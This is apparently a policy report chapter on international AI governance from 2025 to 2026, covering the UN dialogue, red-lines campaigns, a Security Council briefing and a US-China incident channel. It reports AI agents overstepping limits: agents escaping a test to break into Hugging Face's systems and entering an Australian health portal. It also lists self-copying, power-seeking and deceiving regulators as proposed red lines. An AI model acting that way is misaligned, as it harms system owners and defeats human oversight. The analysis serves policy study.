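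A forum of this kind can also bring in information that a smaller one would miss. The Scientific Panel reports that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It also notes that safeguards may not suit local habits, such as East Africa's reliance on mobile money. People in the affected countries are likely to discover such failures before a developer in California does.

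The argument against the dialogue is that participants in a forum open to everyone can agree on very little. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij supports the dialogue but concedes that the inclusiveness that makes it legitimate also makes real agreement harder. The agenda adds to the difficulty because the resolution lists seven subjects, from open-source software to human oversight, for a two-day meeting. The UN's own AI work is also scattered. An official told the Geneva meeting that 66 UN bodies were running 623 AI projects, only 87 of which involved more than one body.

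It is fair to criticize the diplomats as slow. The scientists wrote their report in about three months, but if governments do agree on common understandings in 2027, it will be three years after they decided to start the dialogue, and the result will still be non-binding. A speaker in Geneva who works with AI companies worried that any rules would be out of date by the time governments finished them.

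The dialogue seems best suited to subjects where most countries have something to offer or request, such as training, languages, child protection and perhaps a common definition of an AI incident. It is badly suited to setting danger thresholds for frontier models, because few governments could check whether a company had crossed them, and those that could would be reluctant to discuss the details in front of 163 delegations. But if a few powerful states set the thresholds among themselves, the others will again have no say over risks they share. Those countries may also turn to other institutions for governing AI, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that China wants to build an alternative set.

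Sending delegates to New York also costs money. The resolution encourages donors to pay for delegates from developing countries but does not guarantee funding. Zambia was still complaining about this in November, less than six months before the next meeting.

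## Scientists, campaigners and company heads at the United Nations

Governments decide what the UN discusses, but people outside government often raise a subject first, as campaigners did with landmines and autonomous weapons. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and campaigners tried to do the same for the most dangerous uses of AI more broadly. Their short text, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

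### The call for red lines

Maria Ressa, later a co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly on 22 September 2025. Three organisations had prepared it: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the start. They included Yoshua Bengio, later Ressa's co-chair, and ten Nobel laureates, among them Geoffrey Hinton and the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos. A few signatories, such as Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, worked for companies that the call would restrain.

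A red line is a ban on something considered too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. It is stricter than the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, because a company that reaches a threshold can usually continue once it has added safeguards. Some red lines would restrict what people do with AI, such as letting it decide to launch nuclear weapons, and others would restrict what an AI system can do, such as copying itself without permission. The second kind is harder to enforce, because a developer would have to show that a model will not do what the red line bans.

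The call itself contains no list of red lines. It leaves the choice to governments, but the organisers suggested examples.

| Example of a red line | What governments had agreed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | The General Assembly demanded human control in 2025, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against |
| Weapons that kill without meaningful human control | Experts in Geneva will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, which may not be binding |
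| Social scoring and mass surveillance | The EU's AI Act bans social scoring; the Council of Europe's treaty only asks parties to consider bans |
| AI that helps people to make weapons of mass destruction | Older treaties ban biological and chemical weapons; ministers in Seoul planned thresholds for AI, but the next summit set none |
| AI that copies itself or that people cannot shut down | Ministers in Seoul called the evasion of human oversight a severe risk; the Paris and New Delhi declarations do not mention it |

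The call therefore combined old disputes with newer dangers that no forum was dealing with. The mix helped it attract signatures, since a human rights group and a biologist could both find something to support. But it also gave most large governments at least one example to dislike.

### How governments answered

The Security Council debated AI two days after the launch. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* reports that Kratsios also called existential risk, the idea that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, an "ideological fixation".

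Other governments were friendlier to cooperation but had their own ideas about it. David Lammy, then Britain's deputy prime minister, said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations summary of the debate. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI. But *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents President Xi Jinping's initiative as the way to reach it.

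The signatories had asked for an agreement with strong enforcement to be in operation by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In early December they had no such agreement, and even the organisers' easier goal of a resolution or joint ministerial statement to start treaty negotiations was still out of reach. The 15-month timetable had some basis, since it matched Bonnie Docherty's estimate for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but that estimate assumes that governments have already agreed to negotiate.

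France has come closest to taking up the subject. In autumn 2026 President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people, in Paris and online, including heads of government, leaders of the main AI companies and researchers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026) reports that, according to Macron, they supported independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. On 9 November the Élysée published its *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which refers to a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. Macron's priorities would help governments notice that a model had become dangerous, but they do not include a ban.

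### Talks between Chinese and Western scientists

Scientists from China and the West had already written a list of red lines together 18 months before the call, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. This is a Track 2, or unofficial, dialogue, and its participants are experts who do not speak for their governments. They can explore an idea without committing anyone to it, and because they need not discuss classified programmes, a meeting exposes few state secrets.

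The dialogues have produced several joint statements. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, participants met at Ditchley Park in England. They recommended that governments register the most powerful models, require independent audits and set red lines that would require shutting down any system that crossed them. They also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

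In Beijing in March 2024 they named five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

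The last one matters most for enforcement, because inspectors could not rely on tests of a model that could deceive them.

At the Venice meeting that September, participants turned to institutions and called for agreements on how states would respond to an AI emergency, for developers to demonstrate safety before their systems exceed certain capabilities, and for research into verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they returned to red lines and stressed that other countries must be able to verify compliance.

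The evidence that these efforts have influenced governments is mostly circumstantial. Two months after the Beijing meeting, ministers at the Seoul summit warned about models that help to make weapons, deceive people or copy themselves, which is close to the scientists' list. But a safety policy that Anthropic published in September 2023 covered some of the same dangers, and British officials had written about them before the Bletchley summit, so the ministers could have taken the ideas from those sources.

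The participants' careers are firmer evidence, at least of access. Bengio now co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel. Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University who has taken part in the dialogues, also advises the Chinese government on AI governance. Such people can bring arguments from private meetings into official ones, although outsiders cannot easily see when they do.

Better evidence of whether these dialogues influence policy may take decades to appear. Western and Soviet scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences in 1957. In 1999, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that such contacts had influenced Soviet arms control policy. The dialogues on AI bring together people who were mostly worried already. Their agreement shows that scientists from different countries can see the same dangers, but it is much weaker evidence of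 whether the Chinese or American government would accept a limit.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

The Security Council has held several formal meetings on AI. Britain convened the first in July 2023 and the United States the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held a debate in September 2025. The meeting France convened on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) explains.

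France had to explain why this was a matter for the Council, which deals with threats to peace. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry that they could use to cause harm. Recent events also helped its case. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

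Four people briefed the Council: Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests.

| Speaker | Main requests | How these would affect the speaker's own organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, licences for frontier AI and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | His non-profit, LawZero, works on safe design and might attract more support |
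| Altman | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing weaknesses | OpenAI would have to report its own incidents, but could help to write the standards |
| Amodei | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways for states to assess models and verify promises, common tests and a notification system | The ban would cost Anthropic little; verification would open its models to inspection |
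| Delangue | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents do, disclosure standards and more open-source AI | Hugging Face's business depends on openly shared models |

All four wanted some form of incident reporting. Amodei came closest to the campaigners, because the ban he proposed amounts to a red line, though he did not call it one. He presented it as a narrow agreement that every country could support. It would also be among the easiest red lines to accept, since the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have already renounced biological weapons.

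The speakers disagreed about the companies' responsibility. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that he also told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Bengio was less willing to let the companies pass the problem to governments. He said that the companies had said they would slow down if they could, and that they were able to.

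Delangue thought that describing AI systems with science-fiction imagery, or as if they were human, could frighten the public and lead to bad decisions. He worried most about an "asymmetry" of power between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He was the only speaker whose company had been the victim of the July attack, which Altman's company had caused.

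### What the governments replied

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. He compared AI to atomic energy and said the international community "must now regulate" it. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, he also urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and create a global mechanism for governing AI.

Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said of the company heads, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and wanted a single set of global standards. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports both statements. The speech was much closer to the warning Britain obtained at Bletchley than to the New Delhi text it endorsed in February 2026. The G20 includes the United States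 and China, but it works by consensus, so Britain would need to persuade a government that had just refused.

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. He said that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or create new global structures to constrain it. International dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the official statement quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Trump had told an audience during General Assembly week that the United States would reject efforts to control AI while racing China to develop it.

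But the United States did not reject all cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* (2026) reports that in June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that he was open to working with allies on certain security threats. Of the requests made to the Council, a system for reporting incidents fits that position best, because a state could act on a warning about a rogue agent without accepting any limit on its own models.

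China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported global governance and wanted the UN to be its main channel. According to Xinhua, he called for a widely agreed framework, better emergency responses and action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. He said states should develop military AI cautiously and that humans must always make the final decision. He also attacked "small circles" that force countries to choose sides in technology, a complaint that seems aimed mainly at the United States.

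Fu asked for more international rules than Kratsios did, but in Xinhua's account he said nothing about outsiders testing Chinese models or verifying what Chinese companies do. He promoted open-source AI and a new intergovernmental AI organisation in Shanghai, both of which could extend China's influence. His support for governance is therefore weak evidence that China would accept Amodei's verification proposals.

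Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Under those conditions, company heads and campaigners would have no formal part, and one government could block any result.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council had no draft to adopt or veto. A separate statement on AI by four countries was also cautious. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes it as allowing for future work in the Council "without staking any governance claims".

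### The Chinese companies that did not speak

In the days before the meeting, the press expected the Council to hear from Chinese developers too. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on two sources, that DeepSeek would brief members alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, was also invited. The article, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who saw the invitation as a sign of China's growing role.

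The Chinese companies apparently did not speak. On the eve of the meeting, a French official listed only the four briefers who eventually appeared, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, names the same four in its report of the meeting, and it is unlikely to have left out a Chinese company that had addressed the Council. It is unclear from the reports whether the companies declined, Beijing objected or the first accounts were wrong.

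The Security Council heard about the dangers of frontier AI from three company heads whose firms are based in the United States. This was a loss, because Chinese developers would have to follow any common testing standard, and nobody at the meeting could speak for them about whether they would. The speakers at the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, had included Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

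### What outsiders know that governments do not

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country and few officials who could test a model, so they depend on outsiders to explain what the technology can do, and even more to provide evidence. The July attack took place on two companies' computers, and diplomats could discuss it in detail in September because OpenAI had published an account and Hugging Face's investigators had reconstructed what the agents did. Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' real systems during tests.

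Intelligence agencies may know of other incidents, but they often cannot describe them without revealing a source. Companies can speak more freely about their own failures, which makes them useful witnesses. But no international rule requires developers to tell the Council anything, so diplomats hear from them only about the incidents they notice and decide to disclose.

Delangue's proposal would reduce that dependence. The full record of an agent's actions would let independent experts see what instructions it had, what it tried and whether it hid anything. But such a record could also show other attackers which methods worked, and reveal private data or a company's techniques. The records of an AI agent working for an army would be even more sensitive. Governments would probably have to decide who could see the records and when, and whether military agents were exempt, before they agreed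 to make sharing compulsory.

Campaigners supply less technical evidence, but they can create public pressure. The red lines call gave journalists a deadline for judging governments and grouped several dangers under one memorable name. It has not yet produced an agreement. When the company heads spoke a year later, ministers had a recent attack to discuss, and the incidents of 2026 probably did more than the call to bring the subject before the Council.

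### Whether companies seek rules that suit them

Critics suspect company heads of asking for regulation that would help their own businesses. A licence for frontier AI, for example, could require tests that OpenAI can afford but a new competitor cannot. A company that helps write a testing standard may write one that its own models already pass. Even a warning about catastrophe can be good publicity, because it suggests that the product is very powerful. Delangue's preference for open-source tools also fits his company's business.

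Bengio told the Council he knew that many people regarded the warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the dangerous behaviour. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, and few companies would choose to publicise an attack by their own product. However, it does not show that the rules the companies prefer are the right ones.

A rule can be good even if a company stands to gain from it. DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, long resisted controls on them. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and critics said it expected to profit from substitutes. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. DuPont's motives mattered less than the ability of scientists outside the company to measure the damage and judge the remedy.

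Outsiders can judge much less about frontier AI because developers control most of the evidence, so it makes sense to look at what the companies do when keeping a promise goes against their interests. By the time Altman and Amodei addressed the Council, both their companies had weakened or dropped promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Company heads might answer that no company can safely stop alone while its rivals continue, and that this is why they want governments to act. Bengio called the race "the product of choices, choices made by the companies themselves". Both views can be partly right, since one company's pause would not end the race, but a company can still keep the promises it has made or accept outside checks before the law requires them.

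The request for verification is the most telling, because verification would expose the companies' own models and methods. They could make their support more credible by voluntarily giving foreign testers access.

### Who elected the campaigners?

A different objection to campaigners is that nobody elected them. A Nobel prize in chemistry does not give the winner authority to decide how much surveillance a country should allow, and 200 famous signatures are weak evidence of what the public wants. Most of the burden of a ban would also fall on people other than the signatories. A government could reasonably say that it has to weigh the dangers campaigners warn about against medical progress, jobs and defence, while a campaign can concentrate on a single danger.

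The usual reply to the objection that campaigners are unelected is that they only make proposals. Henry Dunant had no electoral mandate when he promoted the first Geneva Convention, and governments were free to refuse it. They are also free to refuse the call for red lines, as its results so far show. The objection would be stronger if unelected people were writing the rules in private, and a company that decides by itself what its models may do is closer to that position. Altman seemed to accept this point about his own industry when he conceded that such decisions need democratic processes.

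Company leaders and civil society groups do not have equal access. The Council can invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and in practice the government holding the presidency proposes the speakers. France chose three company heads and one scientist, but no one from a human rights group, a union or the red lines campaign. Bengio had signed the call, but he was there as co-chair of the Scientific Panel. Macron's talks in Paris also brought company leaders together with heads of government. After the July dialogue in Geneva, civil society coalitions had complained that they had few chances to talk to governments directly.

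Ministers have an obvious reason to prefer company heads, who, unlike campaigners, can change how a model behaves and know things that governments want to learn. But a government that wants to know who a system would harm, or whether a company's proposed rule would shut out competitors, needs witnesses without a product to sell. The UN does not always distinguish between company witnesses and independent ones. In its notice for the Security Council meeting of December 2024, it promised "one or more civil society representatives". The outside speakers were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

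## The US–China dialogue and incident channel

On 23 September 2026, the day the Security Council heard from AI company heads, Xi Jinping began a three-day state visit to Washington. By the end of the visit, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

The two governments have good reasons to deal with each other alone. Their companies build nearly all frontier AI, so a bilateral agreement could cover most of the models that worry people. An official can also admit an embarrassing accident to one rival more easily than to 163 delegations. President Trump said in November that he and Xi would arrange "joint guardrails" "because there really is no third place", as Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*.

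Washington also seems to treat these talks as an alternative to wider ones. At the November APEC summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, but it also talks to Washington. Other governments may therefore find that the United States and China have already settled the few AI subjects Washington is willing to discuss.

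### From Geneva to Washington

In November 2023 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that their officials should discuss AI. The officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about US restrictions on their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It leaves large gaps, since software could still advise the person who decides, or give a false warning of an attack, and neither side can inspect the other's command systems. When the General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for the same human control in 2025, the United States, under a new president, voted against it and China abstained.

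The present talks grew out of trade diplomacy. When Trump and Xi met in Busan in October 2025, they set up two tracks for regular contact between senior officials (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead the economic track, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, lead the political one. In Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

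On 20 September Bessent met He at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a means of communication, not as anything like a treaty. Xinhua, China's official news agency, covered the AI discussion in one sentence at the end of its account of the trade talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and left out the American proposal. China accepted the proposal less than a week later.

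### Two statements, two names

The White House published its account of the agreement on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | China's State Council | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | They agreed "on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | The name, and whether the dialogue already exists |
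| Its purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" | The name |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | An earlier meeting would satisfy only the American wording |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" | The name |

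The White House and State Council sentences match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording in advance and left each side to insert its own term. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House said the two leaders had chosen this name. The State Council, however, kept writing "AI".

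The difference could affect what counts as an incident. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. By that definition, an accident with an ordinary agent would not be an "SI incident", and a government that wanted to stay silent could use this as a justification. American officials do not appear to use the word so strictly, since Bessent also applies it to present models.

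The two sides' later descriptions differ more. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to create a direct channel for prompt alerts about serious incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the speech. China's public summary does not list work on testing or human judgement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Xi had told Trump that the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI, which is a broader and vaguer aim. Neither side promised to develop AI more slowly.

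China's foreign ministry also announced that the two countries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry gave few details. The military memorandum and the AI channel could overlap awkwardly, because it may be unclear at first whether a company's AI agent or an army's was responsible for a break-in.

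### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour. In Shenzhen that day, they and President Putin of Russia issued a joint declaration promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, without setting a date. Trump and Xi released no joint text on AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) attributes the agreement on AI only to Trump, who said that he and Xi thought guardrails were good. Xi's position, as Faisal quotes it from Xinhua, was that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

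The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent. He told the television channel CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed on it, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes three versions from the same interview:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
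- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These versions would restrict armies very differently. The broadest would bar a ship's defensive gun from choosing its own targets. The narrowest would let both armies carry on as before, since no army is known to have launched a major operation without a human involved. People were also involved in the strike on the school in Minab. Requiring involvement is also weaker than requiring the "control" over nuclear use that Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024.

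Xi may well have agreed to something of this kind, because China has long said that humans must make the final decision in war. But a commander could not follow the understanding without knowing which version the presidents meant. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work. On the day of Bessent's interview, governments in Geneva were weakening the mandate on autonomous weapons, partly to win over the United States.

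It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the dialogue. Two days before that meeting, they had not announced a separate date. There is no public sign that they held a separate session afterward, or that in November they produced a written definition, drew up a list of contacts or tested the channel. Officials may have met in secret. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

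### What a working channel needs

Two governments can connect a telephone line in a few days. For the line to be useful in a crisis, they have to settle five other things beforehand:

- A threshold tells officials which incidents to report. If it is too low, trivial reports bury the serious one, and if it is too high, nobody ever uses the channel.
- A contact point is an office that answers at any hour and can reach people with authority to act.
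- A time limit stops a government from waiting until it has a complete or flattering account.
- Minimum content stops it from reporting only that "an event" has occurred.
- An agreed response tells the recipient what to do, such as confirming receipt, asking questions and waiting a set number of hours before accusing anyone in public.

EconoTimes found no public information about the threshold, the staff or the response. Governments have faced the same choices before in agreements on three other kinds of danger.

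The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in 1963, after urgent messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Each side wrote in its own language. During the 1967 war in the Middle East, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft flew towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why the aircraft had been sent, so that Soviet commanders would not think the United States was joining the war.

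The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with a more routine danger. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely, sometimes colliding, and aircraft had buzzed the other side's ships. The two navies agreed on signals and on conduct to avoid, such as aiming guns at each other in mock attacks. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and met nearly every year to review complaints. The meetings mostly continued through the worst years of the later Cold War, probably because naval officers ran them with little publicity.

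After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for more than two days, until after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Governments responded that September by adopting the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which both the United States and China have joined.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Nuclear accidents, 1986 | US–China AI channel, early December 2026 |
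|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | An emergency, as each leader judges it | Collisions, damage and other incidents at sea | A release of radiation that could affect safety in another country | "Serious" incidents, without a public definition |
| Contact point | Terminals in both capitals, always working | Naval attachés | National offices and the IAEA, available at all hours | Not public |
| Time limit | Prompt delivery to the leader once a message arrives | Usually three to five days' warning of dangerous exercises; none for incidents | "Forthwith" | "Promptly", in Bessent's account |
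| Minimum content | None | "Appropriate information" | Time, place, cause, likely spread and protective measures, as far as known | Not public |
| Agreed response | None | Annual review | Prompt answers to questions from affected states | Not public |

The nuclear convention is the best model for the text of an AI notice. Its threshold is whether an accident could harm another country, so a state can send a warning before it has settled the cause. It also lets a state provide information in confidence. It does not oblige governments to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five main nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

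But a radiation leak is easier to verify than the origin of a cyberattack. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which scientists later traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that an accident had happened there, but its neighbours at least knew about the cloud. An AI agent that breaks into a computer system leaves traces much like those of a human hacker, and its victim may not notice the break-in. An AI channel would therefore depend more on the sender's honesty than the nuclear convention does.

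### The Medicare incident

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes reports that this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise and that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. The Australian government did not learn of the incident until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

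The new channel would not have helped Australia, because it connects only Washington and Beijing. But suppose the agent had entered a similar portal in China. Chinese security officials might have found that someone using American computers had got into a government system, and would have had good reason to suspect American spies. The table shows a hypothetical notice Washington could have sent.

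| Item | What the notice could contain | What Washington might withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An American company's agent entered closed parts of a named portal during a test | Other systems the agent had tried to enter |
| Time | The first and last moments of access | When the company noticed, if it had waited to report |
| Cause | An accident, which no government agency had ordered | The agent's task, the training method and the design of the test |
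| Effect | Which data the agent could reach, and no sign that it had copied personal records | The complete record of what the agent did |
| Weakness | Enough for the portal's staff to close it | Anything that would also work against American systems |
| Present state | The company has stopped the agent, and a named office will answer questions | The model's full abilities, and whether US agencies use it |

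The statement that nobody had ordered the break-in would matter most to Beijing, but Beijing could not check it. A government that had used an agent to spy would say the same thing. Precise times would help because Chinese officials could compare them with their own records. They would also be more likely to believe a notice that disclosed access they had not yet found.

The threshold Bessent proposed in September might exclude this incident, because it caused little damage and few people would call health statistics a matter of national security. Yet a government's suspicion depends more on who got in than on what they took. A rule covering any unauthorised entry into a government system by an AI agent would include this incident and require less judgement than a rule about seriousness. It would need an exception for deliberate spying, which no state would report, but dishonest senders could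 also use that exception to conceal incidents.

A time limit for governments to warn each other would not have been enough either, because Washington can warn Beijing only about accidents it knows of, and in a case like this the developer knows first. If the developer takes three months to report an accident, a 24-hour rule between governments saves little time. The channel would work much better if each country also required its developers to report such accidents quickly.

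### Chips, copied models and mistrust

The dispute over chips is the most obvious threat to the arrangement. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and Stanciuc reports that reopening these controls has been Beijing's most consistent request. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept them out of the September talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Trump and Xi met anyway, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes them as conspicuously friendly.

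That is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a dispute over chips need not end the talks on accidents. But China has cut off contacts in anger before, and an incident channel is of little use if one side closes it during a crisis. China suspended several military dialogues in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

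The two governments also disagree about distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Before the Beijing summit in May, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September, three US security agencies made the accusation against six named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

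This dispute will probably harm the exchange of testing methods more than the incident channel. An American company that believes a Chinese rival has copied its model will hesitate to explain how it tests the next one, but it can report an accident without describing its tests. But Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (quoted in Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). A government that believes this has a strong reason to hide any accident that would reveal how far its companies have progressed.

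Either country could also mistake an accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to send a notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A poorly designed channel might make the problem worse. Today, the victim of a break-in can infer very little from silence. Once the channel exists, the victim may take silence as a sign that the break-in was deliberate, when the company has simply not yet told its government.

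### The case for narrow, private talks

The former US officials whom Chow interviewed defended the dialogue as a way for Washington to learn about China's progress, risks and vulnerabilities in AI. Bessent made a similar point when he praised a move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. This argument may persuade American officials, but Chinese officials can read it too, and if Beijing comes to see the talks as a way to collect intelligence, it will send diplomats who know as little as possible.

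A better argument is that neither country gains by abandoning a working warning system, because avoiding accidental conflict, unlike limiting frontier AI, is a coordination problem. The channel also exposes little, because the sender chooses what to reveal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, although he warns that distrust could slow even these. In *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a California research group, argues for regular contact. Officials who already know each other will find it easier to judge whether a strange message is sincere.

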